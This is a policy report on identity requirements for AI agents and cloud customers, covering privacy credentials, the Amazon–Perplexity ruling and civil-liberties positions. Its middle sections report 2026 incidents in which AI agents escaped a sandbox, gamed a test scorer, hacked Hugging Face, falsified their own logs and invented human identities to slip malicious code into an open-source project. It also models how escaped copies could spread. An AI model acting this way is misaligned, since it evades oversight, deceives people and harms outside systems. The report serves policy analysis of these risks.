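Most existing standards are voluntary and come from companies. The roundtable counted four major payment standards from the past year, including x402 and Google's AP2. In AP2, which is close to the second design, the user signs "mandates" that describe what her agent may buy. Some cloud-based agents also sign their web traffic, so a site can check which company operates them.

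Governments have done much less. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, asked for comments on applying existing identity standards to agents, but the request imposed no duties. Britain's Treasury has signaled that its new payments rules will cover agents. Participants in the roundtable said the law had no recognized framework for letting an AI agent make payments for someone. No federal or state bill requiring every agent to show who runs it appears to have become law.

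The roundtable also expected merchants, rather than customers or regulators, to decide which agents could do business. That would make identification a condition of shopping, and no agency would be taking public comments on the requirement.

### A credential without a name

A zero-knowledge credential could show that a real person is behind an agent without naming them. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) developed the underlying idea in *Personhood credentials*. They proposed that a trusted issuer give each person at most one credential, whose use nobody could trace, even if the issuer and websites combined their records.

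In a typical version, the user's phone holds a signed credential like the one for age checks, and the credential contains a secret number s. For each service v, the phone computes a pseudonym

P = H(s, v)

where H is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The phone then proves that P comes from a validly signed credential, without revealing s or the credential. To send an agent, the user signs a statement under her pseudonym that the agent acts for her until Friday. She has the same pseudonym whenever she returns to a shop, so the shop can ban her or limit how many agents she sends. Her pseudonyms at two different shops look unrelated.

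A limit on how many agents each person can vouch for would hinder an AI system that copies itself. If the limit were three, a program that needed accounts for 3,000 copies would have to steal, buy or borrow 1,000 people's credentials, which is possible but much harder than creating 3,000 email addresses.

In this basic version, even an investigator with a court order cannot unmask the user from the credential alone. In a solution that Camenisch and Lysyanskaya described in 2001, the phone also encrypts the user's name so that only a chosen trustee can read it, and proves that the encrypted name matches the one on her credential. The shop stores the encrypted name, and a judge can order the trustee to decrypt it. The designers can also split the decryption key among, say, five organizations and require three to cooperate, so that one corrupt official cannot unmask anyone.

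Privacy advocates who accept this idea consider it better than uploading a passport to every business. Officials would need a reason to unmask each person. For investigators, the main weakness is that the name may belong to a fraud victim or to someone who rented out a credential.

Other advocates object that a new government could change a promise about who may use the key. The EFF made a similar objection in the 1990s to the Clipper chip, a federal plan for encrypted telephones that would have let two agencies hold the keys. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin pointed out in a 2025 essay on digital identity that even the version without a trustee has a weakness. A government that forces someone to hand over s can compute H(s, v) for every service and recover all her pseudonyms. Buterin also disliked the limit of one credential per person, because people who want privacy often need several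 separate identities.

The EFF raised a more practical objection in July 2025, arguing that zero-knowledge proofs alone do not make digital ID private. They don't stop a business from asking for more information than it needs, or from collecting a visitor's internet address along with the proof. Many more businesses might also demand ID checks if the checks were cheap and easy. This seems the most serious objection, because better cryptography would not solve it.

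### The Ninth Circuit and Amazon's shopping rules

The first important court fight over an AI agent that didn't identify itself was between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose web browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay out of customers' accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Comet broke both rules and that Amazon could not tell the assistant from a human customer. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 law against breaking into computers. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

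Two groups of civil-liberties organizations filed briefs supporting Perplexity in April. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the browser company Mozilla joined, explained that the Comet browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon. Its assistant reads what the browser displays and may send some of it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so EFF argued that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon.

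The Ninth Circuit agreed on August 4 and vacated the injunction. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the hacking law to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The law punishes "whoever" gains access without authorization, and the judges concluded that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminals. EFF noted with satisfaction that the court had praised its explanation of the system.

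The judges decided only that Amazon would probably lose under the hacking law and a similar California statute. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and wrote in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group that backed Amazon's rehearing request, complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

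Amazon soon turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21. The evening before, it had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse could not see passwords. Amazon could evidently recognize Muse without Muse identifying itself, though one large company's agent may be easier to recognize than thousands of small ones.

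In the ruling, the judges did not treat the agent as someone who could break the law, which suggests that an identity rule should identify the person behind an agent. The ruling does not give anyone a right to send an unidentified agent, since a website can still forbid or block one.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also assumes that an agent has a user who directs it. The judges observed that Perplexity's assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on its user's direction, in a passage reproduced by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). An agent that rented its own server and took orders from nobody would have no user to hold responsible. A court would have to decide whether the person who released it had accessed the computers it broke into, a question the Ninth Circuit did not consider.

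### What the privacy groups have said about agent identity

It is unclear whether the EFF, Coin Center or any similar group has taken a detailed position on Know Your Agent. Based on their views on related questions, at least the EFF and the ACLU would probably oppose an identity requirement for all automated software.

The closest precedent is a 2018 California bill on bots. An early draft would have made online platforms investigate and remove suspected bots that did not disclose what they were. The EFF objected that a person wrongly reported as a bot might have to reveal her identity to prove she was human, and legislators removed the requirement. The final law only forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their votes. It does not require the bot's owner to give a name.

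The April 2026 briefs contain another argument opponents could use. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, defended the automated tools that journalists and researchers use to investigate websites. The EFF described a study in which researchers used such tools to send inquiries to Airbnb hosts. Hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white ones. The study could not have worked if the software had identified itself, because the hosts had to believe the guests were real.

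The EFF also warned that if companies could veto the tools people use to visit their websites, they would block services that help customers compare prices. An ID for every agent would make such blocking easier. A retailer could allow agents from its business partners and block those that might send customers to a cheaper store.

These are good arguments against a general rule, but they are weaker against one limited to agents that move large sums or rent powerful computers. Such a rule would not cover a price-comparison tool. The groups would also struggle to use their constitutional arguments against a company such as Amazon, because the First and Fourth Amendments restrict the government, not private companies.

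## Escaped AI agents in 2026 and the response of privacy groups

In 2026, several organizations reported that AI agents had broken into other people's computers without anyone telling them to, whereas the Ninth Circuit assumed that an agent has a user who directs it. None of the published accounts appears to describe an agent renting or paying for a server, so identity checks on cloud customers would probably not have prevented the break-ins. Privacy groups blamed the developers' poor security and seem to have said nothing about customer identification. Identity checks would matter more against an AI system that had to find and pay for its own computers, though they would be more likely to slow it than stop it.

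### What the agents did

The largest incident began in July 2026 during a routine OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the models as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that supplied them with software. They found exposed login details online for users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used these details and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in between July 11 and 13. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

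Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

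Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents working on them looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check their method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. An agent cheating on a test runs on its developer's computers and has no bills to pay, so it has little reason to rent a server.

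OpenAI agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki and used it to swap notes on their tasks. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that they began making some edits under a site administrator's name on May 26, and that OpenAI apparently knew about the takeover for months before disclosing it.

More disclosures followed. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists an OpenAI break-in at a nonpublic portal of Australia's public health insurance system (Medicare), four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and three companies that Google's Gemini hacked during tests in May.

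The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident. According to its report, which Techdirt quotes, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several human identities to persuade one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The institute first noticed because the agent was using Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses.

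### Whether any agent rented a computer

The OpenAI agents did most of their work on machines that OpenAI ran and paid for. When they used outside computers, they relied on other people's accounts and systems. According to OpenAI's report, agents stored files in a stranger's account at another company, broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and launched part of the attack from that application. In May an agent had used an exposed Hugging Face login to set up a small program that relayed internet traffic. The accounts of the Anthropic, Google and Australian incidents also describe unauthorized access.

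Checking every Modal customer's passport would not have kept the agents out, because they broke into a customer's application. The check would have identified that customer, who was the victim. A rule for cloud customers also would not have covered the fake identities in the British incident, because the agent used them to win a programmer's trust. A government could have made those identities harder to use only by requiring identification for ordinary online accounts, which would affect far more people.

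An AI system might not need outside computers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. If they did so on the company's own chips, they would not have to sign up with a cloud provider.

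None of the 2026 incidents seems to have been a rogue AI outbreak in the sense of a system keeping itself running outside anyone's control. OpenAI could still turn off the models that attacked Hugging Face, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. The incidents are better evidence that agents can break into well-known companies than that they can support themselves.

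### EFF blames the developers

EFF's main concern before the July breach was how governments would use AI. On June 4 its policy analyst Matthew Guariglia testified to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. In his opening remarks, Guariglia (2026) accepted that AI could be "an incredible tool for cybersecurity" but urged caution in using it for cybersecurity and national security. He warned that without proper guardrails it could amplify threats to civil liberties. The longer written version, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D* (2026), also offered options for responsible government intervention.

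Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) argued in *EFF to Lawmakers* that OpenAI could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face breach with long-established practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring. They wanted any new law to focus on immediate, demonstrated risks and to close gaps that let AI companies take unreasonable chances with the public's security.

On November 16, EFF again blamed some of the world's largest technology companies for failing to take basic precautions when they tested AI on internet-connected systems, this time in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026). It also said developers did not detect most of the incidents until long afterward because they monitored the tests poorly.

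OpenAI's own timeline supports the complaint about monitoring. On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5 they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal software service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from the report. OpenAI also acknowledged that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident.

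The claim that basic precautions would have prevented everything is harder to prove. The agents used flaws nobody had known about, so OpenAI could not have installed a fix in advance, though better isolation might have contained the damage. Monitoring could also become less reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the evaluated records contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale.

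EFF's approach also depends on every developer taking the precautions. It would do little about a system that had already escaped or that someone had released on purpose. A supporter of identity checks could agree with everything EFF said about OpenAI and still want another barrier outside the laboratory.

Part of EFF's other advice would help with this problem. In two posts published on October 23, which the community news site anoni.net summarized in *Personal protection and open source maintenance as AI speeds up vulnerability discovery* (2026), EFF warned that AI had made unknown security flaws easy to find and that computers would be compromised more often. It told people to update their software and use password managers, and told companies to contribute money and staff to the open-source programs they rely on. Unlike identity checks, these measures would make computers and accounts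 harder to steal, and they don't require anyone to give a name.

### The argument over the word "rogue"

Glyn Moody, writing for Techdirt in September, objected to calling the agents "rogue" because he thought the word humanized software, which was good for headlines but likely to obscure the important issues. But he described the agents' impersonation of real people as worrying and reported researchers' calls to slow AI development.

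Moody's criticism suits EFF's position, because a company is easier to blame for a badly run test than for a machine that rebelled. The word can still be useful if it refers only to a loss of control. If nobody could turn a program off, officials would have to find the computers it was using, whether or not it had anything like a motive.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute that often opposes government surveillance, published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026), which urged the government to evaluate systemic failures with the aim of meaningful regulation. The Brennan Center and EFF were both open to regulating AI companies, which would affect far fewer people than an identity requirement for everyone who rents a server.

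It is unclear whether EFF, the Brennan Center or any other privacy group has taken a position on customer identification as a response to these incidents. They had little reason to bring it up, since no escaped agent is known to have signed up with a cloud company and no member of Congress seems to have proposed identity checks for all customers.

### What METR told the Senate

On September 30 a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the Hugging Face incident, wider patterns in the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. He told the senators that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had observed AI systems do (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

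In *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, Liu (2026) reports that Painter said the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by interfering with logs. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of a much more ambitious goal. Senator Andy Kim worried that nobody knew how many such incidents had happened, since companies might never report many of them.

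The senators mostly wanted to hold developers liable. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, wanted AI developers to face product-liability standards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the hearing that laws on negligence and defective products might already apply. He thought criminal laws would be harder to use because they often require proof of human intent. He asked Congress to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, in cases where agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure.

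Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organization Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations and stronger monitoring. He also wanted developers to keep models' reasoning readable to people. Customer identification does not appear to have been a significant topic at the hearing.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI the day before under California's computer-access law. The group asked for an order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and OpenAI called the suit meritless. Nobody had directed the agents to enter Hugging Face, so the case could address the question that the Ninth Circuit left open in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity.

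Other proposals also focused on the models and the companies running them. In August, the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) called for a way to shut down escaped systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require developers, services that host AI models, and users to secure the systems they control. A duty to secure a system is different from a duty to identify its customers, but a regulator could decide that a hosting service was not secure unless it knew who its customers were. Identity checks might then be introduced without Congress debating them separately.

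### Preventing a rental

The best evidence that identity checks could stop an AI system comes from RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025. It measured whether models could obtain money and computing power, steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy the model to another computer and keep it running there. Given ten tries at a task, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. Payment and identity checks were among the hardest obstacles for the models of the time.

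This result comes from models of early 2025, and a check that stopped them may not stop the models of 2027. The agent in the institute's 2026 incident invented several people and used them to try to deceive a real programmer. Deceiving a programmer is easier than satisfying a company that asks for documents, but the incident suggests that newer models would do better on the parts of the test that involve posing as a person.

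In 2026, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether models could break into other computers and set up working copies of a model there. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. This is stronger evidence against relying on identity checks than models passing those checks would be, because a system that takes over computers never has to apply for an account. Test targets are often easier to attack than a well-run company's servers, but agents have broken into those too, at Hugging Face.

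A large AI model needs a server with several AI chips, however, and the owner of such an expensive machine is likely to notice if somebody else is using it and can then turn it off. A customer who rents a server and pays the bill attracts much less attention and can stay for months. Renting may therefore be the most reliable way for an AI system to support itself, even if it is not the easiest, and identity checks would apply to it.

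In June 2026, researchers at IC3, an academic group that studies blockchains, warned that an AI system could use stolen accounts or services that don't require identification. The real owner of a stolen account may have passed every identity check years earlier, and a United States rule requiring identification would not bind every provider abroad. Having to pay might not stop the system either, because an agent can already open some wallets with only an email address.

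An identity check also cannot stop a person from renting a server in her own name and letting an agent use it. She may be running an ordinary business, and the provider cannot know whether the agent will still obey her in six months.

An identification requirement would probably stop less capable AI systems, and those without human help, from renting computing power from companies that enforced it carefully. This would help, because the first system to try may not be the most capable. But a capable system could still steal computing power.

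### Slowing the spread

Identity checks could be useful without being impossible to pass. Qu and colleagues' condition for survival was that an agent must start new copies faster than people remove the old ones. Suppose that each copy starts an average of r new copies a day on rented servers and s on computers it gets in other ways, while defenders remove a fraction d of the copies each day. The number of copies grows if

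r + s > d.

Identity checks reduce r but not s. With invented values of 0.3 for r, 0.25 for s and 0.2 for d, the number of copies grows by 35% a day and doubles in a little over two days. If checks ended all rentals, the number would grow by only 5% a day and double in about two weeks. If s were 0.1 instead of 0.25, the same checks would make the number shrink by 10% a day until the copies eventually died out.

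Nobody knows the real values of r and s, since no AI system is known to have spread this way outside a test. Palisade's results suggest that s could be high, at least where computers are poorly defended. But the checks could be valuable even if they only slowed the growth. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after its agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In eight days, one copy would become about eleven at the faster rate in the example, and one or two at the slower rate.

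The benefit of identity checks depends on whether they cover customers who rent one server at a time, which a threshold set for frontier training would not do. It also depends on how much delay each check adds. A check that a program can complete in seconds adds almost none, however much personal information it collects, but requiring a person to appear on a video call could add a lot. The call would also delay every human customer, including a company that urgently needs more servers because its website is failing.

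Providers may be able to slow the spread of escaped agents without collecting customers' names. They could limit how quickly new customers add servers, or ask for a deposit. They could also accept personhood credentials, which would limit the number of accounts per person without giving providers passport scans to store.

### Tracing an agent afterward

Even if identity checks fail to prevent a server rental, the records might help investigators find whoever is responsible. A person who launches an agent under her own name and loses control of it would be fairly easy to contact. She might know how to stop it, and the provider could look for other servers on the same account. The records could also deter people from releasing an agent on purpose, if they expected to be traced.

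By contrast, OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI by comparing technical records, and OpenAI's report does not mention using any customer's identity documents. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among the files its agents had left in the stranger's storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after detecting the theft. It had also found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services in its own investigation.

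Those documents would mostly have identified people whose accounts and systems the agents had misused. Their names would have been useful for warning them, but an email address is usually enough. Logs of which computers an agent contacted, and when, would probably help more in finding its other copies. These logs also reduce privacy, because they record what human customers do.

Identity records are also more useful for working out who was responsible weeks later than for containing an outbreak as it happens. The Hugging Face agents gained control of several groups of servers in less time than investigators would often need to obtain and serve a subpoena. Most of the records would also go unread, as most reports on cash transactions do.

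Of these aims, tracing conflicts most directly with anonymity. A provider can slow down new accounts without learning who its customers are, but it cannot give investigators a name unless it or a trusted third party keeps a way to recover one. Even if recovering a name required a court order, anyone running a website on a rented server would leave a record of their identity. If an AI system used a stolen account, the record would identify the account's owner.

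## Forecast of the opposition after a rogue AI outbreak

Suppose an outbreak caused large losses but no deaths, and the government responded by requiring identification from everyone who rents a server. Opponents would probably stop or narrow an agency rule but would probably lose against a clear statute. Large cloud companies would accept a rule that covered only big customers, and Coin Center would concentrate on self-hosted wallets, so the EFF and the ACLU would have few powerful allies in fighting the server requirement. These forecasts and all the probabilities below are the author's estimates.

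### The record since 1970

Opponents of identity and reporting rules for payments, computing and websites have had these results:

| Rule | After a crisis? | Main opponents | Forum | Outcome for opponents | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank records and reports, 1970 | No | ACLU, bankers, bank customers | Supreme Court | Lost | Some claims came too early; customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in bank records |
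| Bank Know Your Customer proposal, 1998 | No | ACLU, EFF, Libertarian Party, banks | Agency comments | Won | Public opposition |
| Bank identification in the Patriot Act, 2001 | Yes, September 11 | ACLU | Congress | Lost | Clear statute |
| IRS demand for Coinbase records, 2016 | No | Coinbase, James Harper, New Civil Liberties Alliance | Courts | Mostly lost | Third-party doctrine |
| FinCEN wallet proposal, 2020 | No | EFF, Coin Center, exchanges | Agency comments | Won | Delay; no official reason in 2024 |
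| Tax reports on digital assets, 2021 | No | Coin Center | Courts | Undecided | Appeals court let part of the suit proceed |
| Cloud customer identification, proposed 2024 | No single crisis | Internet Infrastructure Coalition, CCIA | Agency comments | Stalled | No official reason |
| Tornado Cash sanctions, 2022 | Large thefts | Six users, Coin Center, EFF | Courts | Won | Meaning of "property" |
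| EU cryptocurrency laws, 2023 and 2024 | No | Patrick Breyer, privacy groups | European Parliament | Mostly lost | Legislation |
| Texas age checks, 2023 | No | ACLU, EFF, website companies | Supreme Court | Lost | Intermediate scrutiny |
| FinCEN mixer proposal, 2023 | Yes, Hamas's attack on Israel | Blockchain Association, a16z, privacy groups | Agency comments | Won | Deregulation |
| Tax reports by decentralized finance brokers, 2024 | No | DeFi Education Fund | Congress | Won | Repeal |
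| California age-signal bill, 2026 | No | EFF, open-source developers | State legislature | Partly won | Negotiated exemptions |
| Chips rented to Chinese companies, 2026 | No | No prominent privacy group | Export-control rule | Rule in force | Export law allows rules without prior comment |

Opponents have done best against agency rules. Four of the agency proposals never became final rules, although the agencies could have revived most of the proposals they dropped. Congress repealed the broker rule soon after the IRS finalized it. No court has struck down any of the statutes in the table, but the tax-reporting case is still open.

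Fourteen disputes are a small record for a forecast, and only two of them followed a mass killing. Congress passed the bank identification requirement 45 days after September 11, and it is still in force. FinCEN proposed its mixer rule soon after an attack abroad but withdrew it three years later. The cases are also not fully independent, because the same few groups fought most of them and the second Trump administration's support for cryptocurrency helps explain at least two of the recent wins. That support might not extend to people who rent servers.

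### Three levels of outbreak

The lowest level consists of contained incidents like those of 2026. Agents break into outside computers, but their developer can still turn them off, and the damage is mostly stolen data and repair work.

At the middle level, a population of AI copies sustains itself for months on computers it rents or steals, spreading faster than defenders can remove it. The theft and disruption cost billions of dollars but kill nobody. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that rogue agents could take over the internet. Such a takeover would be at least this serious.

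At the highest level, the outbreak kills many people, for example by shutting down hospitals or a power grid in winter.

How the agents got their computers would also affect the debate. If investigators found that the agents had rented 5,000 servers under false names, an identity check would seem an obvious remedy. If the agents had stolen every computer they used, opponents could argue that a check would have changed nothing. That is a good argument, but it might not be enough. After the September 11 attacks, Congress ordered banks to verify their customers' identities even though the hijackers had opened American bank accounts in their own names.

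### How public opinion changes after an attack

The best evidence on how Americans might react comes from research on terrorism. Two political scientists surveyed 1,488 people by telephone between November 2001 and January 2002. According to Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002), 84% were concerned about another attack on the United States. Even so, 66% opposed government monitoring of phone calls and emails, and 77% opposed searching suspected terrorists without a warrant. But 54% supported a national identification card, one of only three restrictions that a majority supported.

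The survey analysis in *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (Davis and Silver, 2004) found that people who felt more threatened supported civil liberties less, and that people who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberty for safety.

Support for some restrictions faded over the next three years, but support for identification cards did not. Among people who joined the survey in 2004, 62% took the civil-liberties side on detaining noncitizens indefinitely, up from 51% in the first round. The share who defended teachers' right to criticize antiterrorism policy rose from 38% to 48%. But 59% favored an identification card. Trust in the federal government had fallen much sooner, from about 65% just after the attacks to 49% by December 2001.

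An identity check for server customers is more like an identification card than a wiretap, so these results are unfavorable to the EFF. They also fit the 1999 campaign, in which people seemed to object more to banks profiling them than to showing a driver's license.

In Britain, opinion took longer to change. Bombers killed 52 people in London on July 7, 2005, while a national survey of social attitudes was under way. Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic (2021), in *Wait and see?*, compared people interviewed before the attack with people interviewed afterward. Fear of terrorism rose at once. Support for limits on privacy, which they measured with questions about compulsory identity cards, email monitoring, protests and free speech, did not clearly change in the first week. It then rose by about 19% over the rest of the month and stayed near that level until the survey ended in November.

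The first-week result comes from only 237 people, so the survey could have missed a modest change. But the later shift in opinion coincided with more newspaper discussion of counterterrorism policy. Epifanio and colleagues think people followed the media more than politicians, though their evidence for this is only descriptive. If they are right, privacy groups would have a week or two after an outbreak to make their case before opinion moved against them.

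The UK Parliament passed a law creating national identity cards in 2006, but a new government repealed it in 2010, when few people had a card. Opponents who lose after a crisis can therefore get the law repealed after a later election, especially if the system is expensive and unfinished. An identity check that cloud companies had built into their sign-up pages would be harder to remove.

Terrorism also affects opinion less, on average, than the American reaction in 2001 might suggest. *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes* (Godefroidt, 2022) combined about 325 studies with more than 400,000 respondents and found significant but small effects. President Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 85% within days of September 11, but *Terrorist attacks rarely increase trust in political leaders* (Nägel, Nivette and Czymara) found that jihadist attacks in Europe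 seldom produced a similar rise in trust.

An AI outbreak might have a different effect because it could begin with an American company's product. People who blamed the company might demand limits on its business and see little reason to accept limits on themselves.

### What Americans thought about AI in 2026

Polls from the fall of 2026 show strong support for regulating AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. It also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

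Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, including majorities of both parties. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) describes another survey, in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

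None of these polls seems to have asked whether people should have to identify themselves to rent a server. At first, the public's distrust of AI companies would help EFF, which wants lawmakers to regulate developers. But in the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents. People who worry more about human misuse could easily favor requiring users to identify themselves.

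Distrust of politicians might help the opponents more. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Americans had little confidence in either party to manage AI. If distrust has the effect that Davis and Silver found after September 11, people would be less willing to give the government new powers over computing than they were to give it new powers to fight terrorism.

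### Each group's likely position

At the middle level, the groups would probably take these positions on four possible rules:

| Group | Identity for everyone who rents a server | Identity only above a high compute threshold | Identity for hosted agent wallets | Ban on self-hosted agent wallets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF and ACLU | Oppose | Mostly silent | EFF opposes, with little effort; ACLU silent | Oppose |
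| Coin Center and DeFi Education Fund | Mostly silent | Silent | Accept with conditions | Oppose and sue |
| Internet Infrastructure Coalition (mostly small and medium-sized hosting companies) | Oppose | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| CCIA (large technology companies) | Accept with conditions | Accept with conditions | Mostly silent | Silent |

The EFF would almost certainly oppose identity checks for everyone who rents a server (95%). It defended self-hosted wallets because people could use them without an institution's permission, and that argument is stronger for servers because people use them to publish. The main reason for doubt is that neither the EFF nor the ACLU seems to have campaigned against the 2024 cloud rule. But it would be much harder to overlook a rule that explicitly covered every American and was proposed after a famous outbreak.

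Small hosting companies would also oppose it (85%), mainly because of the cost. Coin Center would have some reason to join them, since many people run blockchain software on rented servers, but it would probably save its money for the wallet rules.

A high compute threshold for identity checks would cause little conflict. The EFF might ask for a ban on monitoring what customers run and a guarantee that no agency could lower the threshold without a new law. The guarantee would be important after a middle-level outbreak, because officials would soon want to lower the threshold to catch copies of the AI running on ordinary AI servers.

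Identity checks for hosted agent wallets would fit the way exchanges already work. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026) describes a service that lets customers connect an agent to their own exchange account. Coinbase has already identified these customers, so a rule would cost it little there. It would have more to lose on the wallets it offers to anyone with an email address, and would probably ask for an exemption for small payments. Coin Center would probably accept the rule on similar terms (65%), because in 2020 it accepted reporting requirements for cryptocurrency that matched those for cash.

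A ban on self-hosted agent wallets would be the hardest of the four to write and enforce. A self-hosted wallet is basically a secret key, and any program that can read the key can spend the money. The government could forbid people to give a key to a program, but it would rarely know when someone had. It could instead forbid developers to publish software that lets an agent use a key, but it would then face the argument that code is speech. Coin Center would almost certainly oppose the ban and probably sue within weeks (90%). The EFF would support the suit by filing a brief or representing a client like Matthew Green.

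After an outbreak at the lowest level, the large cloud companies would join the opposition to universal checks, since they would feel little pressure to compromise. If an outbreak killed many people, some groups that would have opposed the checks after a middle-level outbreak would stay quiet for a month or two. The EFF and the ACLU would probably still object, but they would put more effort into getting expiry dates and limits on how officials could use the records.

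### Where the coalition would split

The large cloud companies would be the first to leave the opposition. They could accept an automated identity check if it cost a few dollars, also applied to their competitors, and protected them from lawsuits when a customer deceived them. Small hosting companies would still find compliance expensive, and the EFF would object to the check regardless of cost.

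Proposals to regulate AI developers would cause a second split. EFF's November framework blamed the 2026 breaches on developers' poor security, so EFF would naturally favor duties on developers over identity checks. But CCIA's members include Google and Amazon, which develop AI models as well as rent out servers. They might prefer checking customers' identities to paying for damage done by an escaped model.

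Coin Center would be careful for a different reason. It defends people who publish financial software from liability for what others do with it. If Congress made AI developers liable for their programs' behavior, prosecutors could make a similar argument against the developers of a cryptocurrency mixer. So Coin Center would want any duty to apply to companies that operate AI systems, not to everyone who publishes code. The EFF would probably agree. But Masnick and Moody note in their Techdirt posts on agents that it can be hard to tell which person is responsible for what an agent does.

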